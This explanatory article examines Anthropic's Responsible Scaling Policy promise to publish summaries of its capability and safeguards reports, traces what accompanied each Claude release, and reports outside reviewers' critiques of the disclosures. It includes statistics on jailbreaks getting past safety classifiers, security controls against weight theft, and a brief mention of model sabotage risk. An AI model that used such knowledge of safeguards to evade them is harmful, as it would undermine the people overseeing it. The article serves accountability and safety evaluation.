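# Anthropic's promise to publish summaries of its capability and safeguards reports

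## What Anthropic promised to publish

Anthropic is an American AI company that develops the Claude models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from those models. In the first version, effective 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

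Anthropic substantially revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024 and promised to publish summaries of two kinds of internal document, the Capability Report and the Safeguards Report, when it deployed a model. The promise appeared in versions 2.0 (15 October 2024), 2.1 (31 March 2025) and 2.2 (14 May 2025). Version 3.0 replaced it on 24 February 2026 with company-wide Risk Reports. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), these come out every three to six months rather than with each new model.

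### Thresholds and safeguards

A Capability Threshold is a level of dangerous ability set in advance. Anthropic must strengthen its safeguards once a model reaches that level, or once it can no longer show that the model falls short of it. The default safeguards are the ASL-2 Standard (ASL stands for "AI Safety Level"), whose security measures should stop most opportunistic attackers. The stricter ASL-3 Standard requires deployment safeguards that hold up against persistent attempts at misuse, and security safeguards that protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from thieves such as criminal gangs, terrorist organisations and corporate spies.

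Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) has four thresholds, two for weapons and two for AI research. The lower weapons threshold, CBRN-3, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain, make or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic compares that help with what the same people could have done using the online resources available in 2023, assuming they have funding and up to a year but no specialised expertise. A model that reaches CBRN-3 must meet both halves of the ASL-3 Standard.

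A model reaches the lower research threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. Reaching this threshold requires ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic has identified the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels.

### How a Capability Report comes about

A model first goes through a preliminary assessment, in which staff check whether it is "notably more capable" than the last model that had the full round of tests. Either of two conditions is enough:

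- The model shows at least a fourfold gain in Effective Compute on tests in risky domains. Effective Compute expresses better performance as the extra training compute that would have produced it, so improved algorithms count along with additional hardware.
- Six months of improvements in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities have accumulated. Anthropic counts these in calendar time because it has no measure of their effect.

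The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, can also order a full assessment at their discretion. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) named co-founder Jared Kaplan as the officer. If the model meets neither condition and the officer does not order an assessment, testing under the policy ends.

Anthropic wrote only that it would test models "routinely", so it is less certain how often the preliminary check takes place. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique posted when version 2.0 came out, objected to the word. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the update replied that the policy already meant a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. The critic answered that if the company checks every two months, one check could fall at five and a half months and the next at seven and a half, so the comprehensive assessment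 would start late without breaching the policy. The critic did not expect Anthropic to exploit this and complained mainly that it made the commitment hard to state. The same uncertainty affects the public summaries, because a Capability Report exists only where a comprehensive assessment has taken place.

In the comprehensive assessment, Anthropic has to show that the model is unlikely to reach any threshold, even allowing for improvements that outsiders could plausibly make to it. Staff map the ways someone could cause catastrophic harm with the model, and run tests that give strong evidence that it lacks the necessary skills. They make a serious effort to elicit those skills, using versions without the safety training that might hide them and giving the model the tools and prompting that a realistic attacker would have. They also informally forecast how far the results might improve before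 the next round. Anthropic wrote that the tests and the resulting decision should "ideally" take about a month after the model became notably more capable.

The Capability Report records the findings, argues that the thresholds are sufficiently far away and makes recommendations on deployment. It goes to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether to deploy. If they choose to deploy, they share the decision, the report and any internal or external feedback with the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on policy changes. They must do so "before moving forward", but the policy gives neither body a vote on the individual release.

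### When a Safeguards Report is needed

If Anthropic cannot make the case that a model is far enough from a threshold, it must treat the model as having passed it. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote to the policy that this can happen well before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. The company then upgrades to the required ASL-3 safeguards and runs a follow-up capability assessment to confirm that the model does not need stricter ones.

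The Safeguards Report is the written argument that the upgrade is good enough, and Anthropic writes one for each safeguard that the threshold requires. For deployment, it has to show among other things that:

- the company has mapped how an adversary could misuse the system;
- several layers of defence stand between a user and a harmful answer;
- attackers with realistic resources are highly unlikely to get consistent, seriously dangerous help in red-teaming (tests in which people play the attacker);
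- staff will find and fix jailbreaks, the tricks that get round a model's safeguards, quickly enough.

For security, the report covers the likely thieves and their methods, access controls, monitoring, staffing and plans for independent audits. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer again make the decision, and they must re-approve the safeguards at least once a year. Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 Standard in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4.

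### The promise in section 7.2

The public commitments are in section 7.2 of the policy. Anthropic said it made them to advance public dialogue on regulating the risks of frontier models and "to enable examination of our actions". It promised to release "key information" about the evaluation and deployment of its models, leaving out sensitive details, and listed what this would include.

Anthropic promised to publish "summaries of related Capability and Safeguards reports when we deploy a model". For models that it did not deploy publicly but used for further training or in limited deployments, Anthropic said in a footnote that it "currently" expected it would "likely" share evaluation details with a relevant US government body instead.

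Anthropic also promised to publish its plans for current and future comprehensive assessments and for deployment and security safeguards. It first tried to do this with version 2.0. It posted long descriptions, labelled non-binding, of the ASL-3 safeguards it intended to build on its updates page. It wrote much less about capability assessments, saying that more detail on its methods would follow "in the near future" and pointing to its earlier overviews for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

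**Non-compliance.** Anthropic said it would "periodically" release information on internal reports of possible breaches and on other difficulties in carrying out the policy. The same October 2024 page lists four shortcomings under version 1.0. A round of evaluations finished three days late, and staff had replaced the specified autonomy tasks without updating the policy. Some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin that the old policy required. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and added that its internal Capability Report disclosed the omission of the basic techniques.

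Anthropic promised to commission a third party about once a year to assess whether Anthropic had kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review would not cover "substantive outcomes". The commitment appears in the section on transparency, but Anthropic did not promise to publish the reviewer's findings.

The section also commits Anthropic to asking outside experts for advice on its assessments and to notifying the US government if a model needs more than ASL-2 protection.

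A second footnote gives the address of the updates page, where Anthropic anticipates providing updates "at least every 6-12 months". The footnote follows the sentence about summaries and plans, and its opening word, "These", could refer to both or to the plans alone. The grammar fits the plans alone a little better, because the summaries have their own footnote and timing. But the changelog of version 2.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), describes a public page for both "overviews of past Capability and Safeguard Reports" and future plans, and the announcement of that version also linked to a place for summaries of both kinds of assessment. If the footnote covers the summaries, a reader should be able to find all of them from one page; if it doesn't, Anthropic could put them anywhere, including in the system card, the document it publishes with a model to describe the model's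 tests, results and safeguards.

The promise did not change while it was in force. Section 7.2 and its two footnotes have the same wording in all three versions, apart from the footnote numbers (19 and 20 in version 2.0, 18 and 19 afterwards). The same text therefore applies to a summary published in November 2024 and one published in January 2026. The revisions were to other parts of the policy. Version 2.1, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), introduced the labels CBRN-3 and AI R&D-4, added the higher weapons threshold and split the research threshold in two. Version 2.2 narrowed the group of insiders against whom ASL-3 security has to protect.

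### Who was to see what

The public summary was the most reduced of several versions of each report. The table follows the wording of version 2.2.

| Reader | What Anthropic promised to share | When |
|---|---|---|
| CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | The report | Before they decide |
| Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The report, the decision and any feedback | Before the company moves forward |
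| A subset of staff | A minimally redacted version | No time given |
| Staff with regular clearance | A summary without "highly-sensitive" information | No time given |
| The public | A summary without "sensitive details" | "When we deploy a model" |

Anthropic promised a "summary" to both the public and most of its staff, but did not say that they would get the same one. The exception for the public is also wider, because it covers sensitive details and not just highly sensitive ones. Anthropic did not define either term. It did give one example of what it withholds, a list of the specific weapons-related capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. It treats this list as sensitive, so the public can read the one-sentence definition of CBRN-3 but not the list. Anthropic planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry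 body.

### What Anthropic did not promise

In section 7.2 of the policy, Anthropic promised to publish "summaries" of its capability and safeguards reports, not the reports themselves. The policy's executive summary describes the promise slightly more broadly, as releasing "key materials" with sensitive information removed, which could mean redacted copies of the reports. Section 7.2 is the safer guide to what Anthropic owed because it contains the commitment itself.

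The policy specifies what a Capability Report must argue and what evidence it needs, but it sets no minimum content for the summary, which could run to two paragraphs or a hundred pages. The closest it comes to a standard is its aim of enabling people to examine the company's actions. A bare statement that a model had passed its tests would be a poor summary by that standard, because it would give readers nothing to examine, but it would be hard to call it a breach.

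The promise did not set a deadline in days. "When we deploy a model" most naturally means at or around the time of release, so a summary published months later would not fit. A delay of a week is harder to judge. The promise does not say "before", unlike other parts of the policy, which require Anthropic to inform the Board before moving forward and to publish changes to the policy before they take effect.

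Finally, no outsider had to check a summary against the report behind it. The annual reviewer might confirm that a summary existed, but its accuracy looks more like a matter of substance than of procedure. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* argued more broadly in 2024 that the procedure for major decisions was little more than letting the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and that a more ambitious policy would include strong third-party auditing. A commenter writing for Anthropic replied that no third party could then perform such an audit. A commenter from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and first proposed policies of this type, conceded that METR's capacity was limited but said that the companies' willingness to give access was the bigger constraint.

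A footnote allows the Responsible Scaling Officer or the CEO to interpret the policy where it is unintentionally ambiguous, with the aim of clarifying the text in the next update. The two officials who approve a release can therefore also decide what "summary" and "when" mean.

### Two test cases

If Anthropic releases a model four months after its last comprehensive assessment, and the model shows a threefold gain in Effective Compute, it meets neither condition for a new assessment. Unless the Responsible Scaling Officer orders one anyway, there is no new Capability Report to summarise. The previous model's report is arguably still "related", because Anthropic relies on it to consider the new model safe to release, and a reader could fairly expect a pointer to the earlier summary. The general promise of "key information" might also cover the result of the preliminary check. Separately,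 the ASL-2 Standard requires Anthropic to publish a model card (in practice the same thing as a system card) for "significant new models", describing their capabilities and evaluations. The public would therefore probably get a document, but because of the ASL-2 Standard rather than the promise to publish summaries.

Suppose Anthropic trains a much stronger model and uses it only inside the company. The tests depend on what a model can do, not who can use it, so this model needs a comprehensive assessment and a Capability Report, and staff should see a version of the report. Whether the public should see a summary depends on what "deploy" means. The policy's definition of Deployment Standards covers employees as well as customers, which suggests that internal use is a kind of deployment. The footnote on models not deployed publicly suggests that it isn't, and the footnote is more specific.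 On that reading, Anthropic doesn't have to publish a summary until it releases the model to the public, however long that takes, and the same is true of a "limited" deployment to selected customers. The disclosure to the US government is also only an expectation, though Anthropic must notify a government body if the model needs more than ASL-2 protection.

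## What was published with each Claude model, and when

Anthropic published its capability findings mainly in system cards. It published its main account of safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with two reports on the new ASL-3 protections.

The Transparency Hub, a public page where Anthropic (2026) summarizes each model's system card, is the most convenient record of the releases. The list starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, as of October 2026, ends with Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic lists the month of each release but not the day, and doesn't date the system cards it links to, so readers can't tell from the hub whether a card came out with its model or a week later. Anthropic also edits old entries, for example to note that it has retired a model. The hub is therefore more useful for looking up the findings than for establishing what people could read on release day.

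The table's last three columns draw on the hub, and also on longer documents for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table includes "Cyber" because Anthropic tests for it, although the policy set no formal threshold. Anthropic has used the label CB-1 since version 3.0. It is close to the old CBRN-3 threshold but covers only known chemical and biological weapons.

| Release | Model | Published account | Risks summarised | Decision | Account of safeguards |
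|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | No hub entry | None on the hub | ASL-2 | Not required |
| Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | System card | CBRN, AI R&D, cyber | ASL-2 | Not required |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | Joint system card; two ASL-3 reports of about 25 pages each, dated May 2025 | CBRN, AI R&D, cyber | Opus ASL-3, Sonnet ASL-2 | Detailed, for Opus 4 |
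| Between May and Sept 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Addendum to a system card | None on the hub | ASL-3 | None on the hub |
| Sept 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | System card of about 150 pages, dated Sept 2025 | CBRN, AI R&D, cyber | ASL-3 | No separate section |
| Oct 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | System card | Biology, AI R&D, cyber | ASL-2 | Not required |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | System card | CBRN, AI R&D, cyber | ASL-3 | One sentence |
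| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | System card; sabotage report on 10 Feb | CBRN, AI R&D, cyber | ASL-3 | New cyber measures only |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | System card | Comparison with Opus 4.6 | ASL-3 | None on the hub |
| **24 Feb 2026** | **Version 3.0 replaces the promise** | | | | |
| Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (selected partners) | System card | Cyber | At least equal to ASL-3 for CB-1 | Classifiers and access controls named |
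| Apr 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | System card | Weapons, autonomy, alignment | CB-1 | Classifiers and access controls named |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | System card | Labels only | CB-1 | None on the hub |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 (selected partners) | Joint system card | Labels only | CB-1 | Classifiers and attack tests, mostly cyber |
| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | System card | Weapons, AI R&D, alignment | CB-1 | Classifiers named |
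| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | System card | Weapons, AI R&D, alignment | ASL-3 protections, CB-1 | Classifiers named |
| Sept 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Mythos 5.1 (restricted access) | Joint system card | Weapons, AI R&D, alignment | ASL-3 protections, CB-1 | Reference to Risk Report |
| Sept 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | System card | Weapons, AI R&D, alignment | ASL-3 protections, CB-1 | Reference to Risk Report |
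| Sept 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | System card | Weapons, AI R&D, alignment | CB-1 | Reference to Risk Report |
| Oct 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | System card | Weapons, AI R&D, alignment | CB-1 | Filters named |

### The first two models

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the first model released under the promise, a week after version 2.0 took effect. It has no entry on the hub. Anthropic had just set up the updates page for overviews of past reports, but the page links only to those for earlier models. The upgraded model's own documentation may well contain a summary that the page doesn't link to.

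In the hub's entry for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic wrote that the model's gains in autonomy "did not cross any new capability thresholds beyond those already reached" by its predecessor, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This reads as if the older model had reached a threshold, yet both ran under the ASL-2 Standard. Anthropic may have meant the pass marks of individual tests, or the policy's lower "checkpoint" for software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The ambiguity is awkward because a Capability Report is meant to show how far a model is from the thresholds.

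Anthropic published much more about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It ran two controlled trials in which people had 12 hours over two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other could also use the model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic concluded that the model made people somewhat more productive without significantly raising the risk of real harm. It relied on outside partners for chemical, radiological and nuclear assessments. In cyber tests, the model solved 13 of 23 easy tasks and 4 of 13 medium ones, so Anthropic skipped the hardest tasks. The trial scores are not on the hub, where Anthropic refers readers to the system card for fuller explanations. Because the model stayed under ASL-2, there was no Safeguards Report to summarise.

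### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 reports

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic announced it was applying the ASL-3 Standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside it, stayed under ASL-2. In one bioweapons planning trial, people without an AI model scored 25%, people with Sonnet 4 scored 42% and people with Opus 4 scored 63%, with margins of 11 to 13 points. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 was below the ASL-3 threshold but could not say the same of Opus 4.

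According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic decided after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet that its next most advanced model would get stronger protections, whether or not it turned out to need them. The company wanted to be ready and to start learning from practice. Opus 4 then did clearly better on some weapons-related proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic was still working out whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and said it might go back to ASL-2 if not. Four months later, it still had not decided. The only firm public finding about Opus 4's capabilities was that the model did not need the stricter ASL-4 Standard.

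The report covers both halves of the ASL-3 Standard and matches Anthropic's measures to the policy's criteria one by one. The main deployment measure is a set of classifiers, separate language models that read Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of harmful answers. They initially covered only biological weapons, though the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. The other deployment measures are slower monitoring after the event, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and a vetting process for customers with a legitimate need to bypass the classifiers.

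Anthropic described more than 100 new security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights, so that copying the weights would take long enough for staff to notice. Another requires a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights. Under the policy, Anthropic had expected 5 to 10% of its staff to work on security, and it reported 5.2%.

Anthropic also published the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted version of its internal Safeguards Report, so it went beyond the promised summary. The report contains the argument that the deployment safeguards were good enough, including Anthropic's reading of the standard. The policy required robustness to "persistent attempts" at misuse. Anthropic took this to mean putting significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to harm, and acknowledged that others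 could read it more strictly.

The evidence is specific enough to argue with:

- In a public challenge on chemical weapons questions, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question but only four answered all eight. Those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average.
- The classifiers planned for release blocked 99.7% of a set of 10,000 test attacks built from 25 harmful biology questions.
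- Retraining on variations of known attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%.
- Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak that worked across the whole domain would be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

Anthropic also pointed out weaknesses in this evidence. The public challenge tested older classifiers than the ones Anthropic deployed, which were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to beat. Protection was also weaker against attackers who needed only a little help. Anthropic kept the details of its threat models internal, which makes it hard for outside readers to judge whether it defended against the right threats. It also withheld its account of how the safeguards work when another company hosts the model.

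Anthropic published less about its security safeguards than about its deployment safeguards. The policy required a Safeguards Report for each required safeguard, so an internal report on security should exist. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* refers readers to a fuller report on deployment but to no equivalent on security. The only public account of the security safeguards is about eight pages in that document, and much of it is deliberately general.

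### Smaller releases and Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4.1 as an incremental improvement. The hub has two sentences on its capabilities and documents, which point to the Opus 4 entry and an addendum to the system card. This is sensible for a small update if the addendum gives the new test results.

Anthropic's account of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model, is a better example of a short but informative one. Anthropic compared the model with Claude Sonnet 4, which it had already placed under ASL-2. Haiku 4.5 scored lower in most categories, but it was slightly ahead of Sonnet 4 in one evaluation and slightly ahead of other models in a single task. Anthropic disclosed these exceptions and explained why they did not change the decision. The conclusion relies on the earlier assessment of Sonnet 4, so a reader who doubts that assessment has reason to doubt this one.

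Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the hardest case for the promise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model states that it was not "notably more capable" under the policy and so did not need a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic still deployed it under ASL-3, because it beat Opus 4.1 on many tests and the company couldn't rule out the risks. The card quotes the policy's two conditions for a new assessment, but its section on the release decision gives no figure for the gain in Effective Compute. Readers therefore had to rely on Anthropic's statement that a model with "substantial capability improvements" fell short of the fourfold threshold.

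If there was no comprehensive assessment, there was probably no new Capability Report to summarise. Yet nearly 25 pages of the card cover evaluations under the policy, and the hub's digest of these evaluations includes one exception to the general pattern: on some tasks, such as speeding up the training of an AI model, Sonnet 4.5 exceeded Anthropic's threshold for expert performance. Anthropic therefore seems to have disclosed more than the promise required. It also revised the card after release, but the changelog of 10 October 2025 lists only a correction to an author's name in a footnote.

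In February 2026, Anthropic again did only a preliminary assessment, this time for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It found that the model performed at or below the level of Opus 4.6 on automated tests, and gave it the same ASL-3 protections.

### Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.5 comprehensively and disclosed how close the model came to the next thresholds. On several tests of AI research skill, the model reached scores that Anthropic had set in advance as warning signs. In a trial with biology experts, it was meaningfully more helpful than earlier models, though the resulting protocols still contained errors that would have made them fail. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 did not reach the next thresholds, but that clearly ruling out the higher weapons threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible".

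As the automated tests stopped giving clear answers, Anthropic relied more on surveys of its own staff. It asked seven researchers whether Sonnet 4.5 could fully automate a junior researcher's work, and asked 18 about Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.6, it asked 16 whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Nobody said yes in any of the surveys. Opus 4.6 had maxed out most of the automated tests, so Anthropic relied heavily on the survey. The survey is useful evidence, but outsiders can't rerun it as they could a test, and the respondents work for the company that wants to release the model. Anthropic wrote that these assessments had become "more subjective than we would like".

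Anthropic published part of its Opus 4.6 disclosure after releasing the model. It said in the hub entry that it would "soon" publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, and did so on 10 February 2026.

### Safeguards after Opus 4

Anthropic placed five more models under ASL-3 before version 3.0: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The hub entry for Opus 4 directs readers to the activation report, but the entries for these five models do not summarise the weapons safeguards or mention the May 2025 reports. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote only that it believed the ASL-3 safeguards "are appropriate". The Sonnet 4.5 card has a chapter called "Safeguards and harmlessness", but its opening tests measure whether the model itself refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Anthropic switched off the safety classifiers for the test on harmless requests.

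A reasonable explanation is that the May 2025 report still applied, if the same protections guarded Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic wrote the report about a set of protections that could cover several models, and said that the Responsible Scaling Officer would check whether its argument still held before the company deployed a novel model. But Anthropic needed to tell readers if the old report still applied. The report's evidence also goes out of date as attackers adapt, and nobody outside the company could tell in November 2025 whether Anthropic still expected serious jailbreaks to be available no more than one day in five. Since September 2026, Anthropic has ended several hub entries by referring readers to its latest Risk Report for more on safeguards, which the earlier entries did not do.

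### The page of updates

Anthropic's updates page did not become the library of overviews the company had described. As of its 26 May 2026 update, the page had no capability overview for any model newer than the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and did not mention the two ASL-3 reports. Anthropic also had not posted the further detail on its assessment methods that it had promised there in October 2024. The hub still describes the page as an "overview of past capability and safeguard assessments".

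There are no entries between 14 May 2025 and 10 February 2026, a period in which Anthropic released seven models. That gap of almost nine months is within the 6 to 12 months Anthropic had anticipated. The content is a bigger problem than the timing, because both of the 2025 entries only describe changes to the policy's text. Nearly 16 months passed between the October 2024 plans and the next entry about the assessment of a particular model.

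The only cases of non-compliance on the page are the four shortcomings that Anthropic admitted in October 2024, all from before the promise took effect. Some evaluations finished three days after a three-month deadline, though Anthropic said the extra time had improved them. Staff had left out techniques such as letting the model reason in writing before it answered and taking the best of several attempts. A sixfold safety margin between the tested model and a dangerous one was also missing.

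In three of the four cases, Anthropic changed the policy as part of its remedy. It extended the interval between evaluations to six months, clarified the rule on autonomy tasks, and noted that it could not yet predict the buffer with confidence. For the missing techniques, it changed its practice instead and began tracking such gaps. Changing a rule after breaking it can look suspicious, but readers could see the breach and the explanation together. The page lists no further cases up to May 2026. An entry dated 24 March 2026 describes new channels for staff to report breaches but doesn't mention anything they reported. Anthropic may have had nothing to disclose, but it had promised information on potential breaches and other difficulties, and it never said there were none.

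A yearly outside review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures would have been due around October 2025. Anthropic's updates page lists neither a commissioned review nor any results. The company never promised to publish the findings, so this does not prove that it skipped the review. Anthropic did report outside audits of its ASL-3 security design in May 2025, but those dealt with security controls and would not have shown whether the company was publishing its summaries.

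### Whether a system card counts as the summary

The case for counting the cards as the promised summaries is fairly strong. The policy did not require a particular form, and the cards' sections on the policy contain much of what a Capability Report must contain: the tests, the results and a conclusion about the thresholds. A separate document repeating the same results would have added little. Anthropic published the cards with the models, and the two ASL-3 reports and the Sonnet 4.5 card are all dated the month of release.

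The argument against counting a system card as the promised summary is that a card can't show what the internal report argued. For example, the abstract of the Sonnet 4.5 card describes the weapons and AI research analyses as "mandated" by the policy, but a few pages later the card explains that the policy required no comprehensive assessment. A card can therefore contain a long section of results without a new Capability Report behind it. Even where there was a report, readers don't know whether the CEO saw the same reasoning, or whether Anthropic left doubts or dissenting feedback out of the card.

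The system cards probably satisfy the wording of Anthropic's promise to publish summaries of its capability reports. The first page of the Deployment Safeguards Report identifies the internal document it came from and the kinds of material Anthropic removed. Anthropic could easily have reduced doubt about what the system cards leave out by including a similar note in each one.

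## How outside reviewers rated the published summaries

Several reviewers judged Anthropic's disclosures using only what the company had published. They could tell whether a summary was informative, but unlike METR, which later read private versions of some reports, they could not check whether it was faithful to the internal document it summarized.

### Two senses of "complete"

Reviewers can judge a summary's completeness by whether it tells readers how staff ran each test and what the model scored, or by whether it gives them enough to follow the reasoning from the scores to the conclusion that the model is safe to release. The second standard is harder to meet and closer to the purpose of a Capability Report, which has to make a case about the thresholds.

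Anthropic published each group's score, with margins of error, from the bioweapons planning trial for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. This is a useful account of the test, and readers can calculate from it that Sonnet 4 raised the score by a factor of about 1.7 and Opus 4 by about 2.5.

To check Anthropic's conclusion that Sonnet 4 was below the ASL-3 threshold, readers would need to know how good a plan has to be before it makes a real attack more likely, and why a score of 42% means Sonnet 4's plans fall short of that. They can't learn either from the scores alone. A pass mark doesn't help much unless Anthropic also explains what real-world ability it represents.

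### The STREAM comparison

The most detailed check of the first kind of completeness came in October 2025. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the system cards for Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used STREAM, a standard for reporting AI evaluations that they had developed with others. Its first version applies only to chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

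- the threat that the test relates to, and the results that would raise or remove concern;
- the number and type of questions, and how the testers graded the answers;
- the version of the model, its active safeguards and the techniques for drawing out its abilities (known as elicitation);
- the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs;
- a comparison with human experts, or another reference point;
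- the company's interpretation of the results, including the evidence that would have changed its mind.

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Most of the criteria concern the description of the testing, while the last group deals mainly with the argument.

For most of the tests, two of the authors independently marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three then met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. Before finalising their findings, they sent them to the companies' safety teams, including Anthropic's, and considered any objections. They acknowledged that reasonable people could still disagree with some of the marks.

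Anthropic's report on Opus 4 scored about as well as OpenAI's on o3 and clearly better than Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For its best-documented test, Anthropic at least partially met 11 of the 23 applicable STREAM criteria. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for a test of laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 for a set of longer questions, while Google DeepMind never met more than 5 of 19. These scores are less damning than they look, because the reviewers chose three of the most detailed reports available, and all three companies published before STREAM existed, so none could have used it as a checklist.

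Each company also included details that another left out. All three used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to solve problems with laboratory procedures. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the scores of human experts but no labelled confidence intervals, while Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but no human expert scores. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partially by one or more of the three reports. Much of what Reed and colleagues wanted was therefore already being done by at least one company.

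Small omissions can change what a result appears to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test where the model picks a single correct answer. The test's developer later ran the harder version, where the model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%, an improvement that readers could not see in the original card.

None of the three companies met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues highlighted three of these: example questions, full details of elicitation, and a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

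The reviewers used one of Anthropic's tests to illustrate the first gap. The Opus 4 card describes a private set of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions", which cover biological weapons and the steps for turning an agent into one. Anthropic gave no sample question, so readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan something, or whether a broad summary was enough for a correct answer. This makes it hard to know how much danger a high score indicates.

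Anthropic did better than some companies on the third gap, because it published a threshold for individual tests. But it didn't explain how the results would combine. Readers need to know, for example, whether Anthropic would call a model dangerous if it passed the threshold on two tests and fell short on four. Reed and colleagues wanted companies to publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk. They didn't ask for a rigid formula, and they accepted that companies might revise the set later.

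The comparison leaves out much of Anthropic's evidence. STREAM's first version doesn't cover red-teaming or trials with human participants, both of which Anthropic relied on. It also doesn't cover cyber or AI research tests. The comparison included only one Anthropic system card from the 16 months of the promise. The reviewers had the impression that reporting across the industry had become more detailed over time.

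### Whether the results support the conclusions

In June 2025, shortly after the release of Opus 4, a critic who tracks AI companies' safety claims argued that the reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly didn't support the companies' claims that their models were safe. The models' scores often looked strong, and the companies usually didn't explain why such scores were reassuring. The critic also thought poor elicitation made the models look weaker than they were, and that outsiders couldn't tell by how much.

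**Biological weapons.** Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4 "remained below the thresholds of concern", but didn't say how it reached that judgement. It gave thresholds for many tests without explaining what most of them meant or which tests its conclusion depended on. The critic called the thresholds for the planning trial and the 33 knowledge questions absurd. Anthropic also repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. This is weak evidence of safety, because a model can be less capable than Opus 4 and still be dangerous.

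In its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic said that its models did too well on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, for the test to rule out dangerous abilities any longer. It later reported that the Claude 4 models were below the threshold on LAB-Bench, without mentioning the earlier statement. LAB-Bench also scored highest for documentation among the Opus 4 tests in the STREAM comparison, even though Anthropic had already said it couldn't support a finding of safety.

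Anthropic named two kinds of network challenge as its key indicators of catastrophic risk from cyberattacks. It gave figures for one kind. Opus 4 solved the single easy challenge and one of three medium ones, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved none of the four. For the other kind, Anthropic wrote only that Opus 4 achieved "generally higher performance" on all three simulated networks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had already passed two of them. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 didn't have dangerous cyber abilities, but readers couldn't see how well the model had done on the second indicator.

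Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a group of AI research tasks. METR had previously measured 0.51 for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same tasks. Anthropic noted that the scores weren't directly comparable but didn't explain why. It also gave the models one attempt at each task, though it had once planned to give them ten. Allowing more attempts can raise a score a great deal. Google DeepMind's score on its only AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

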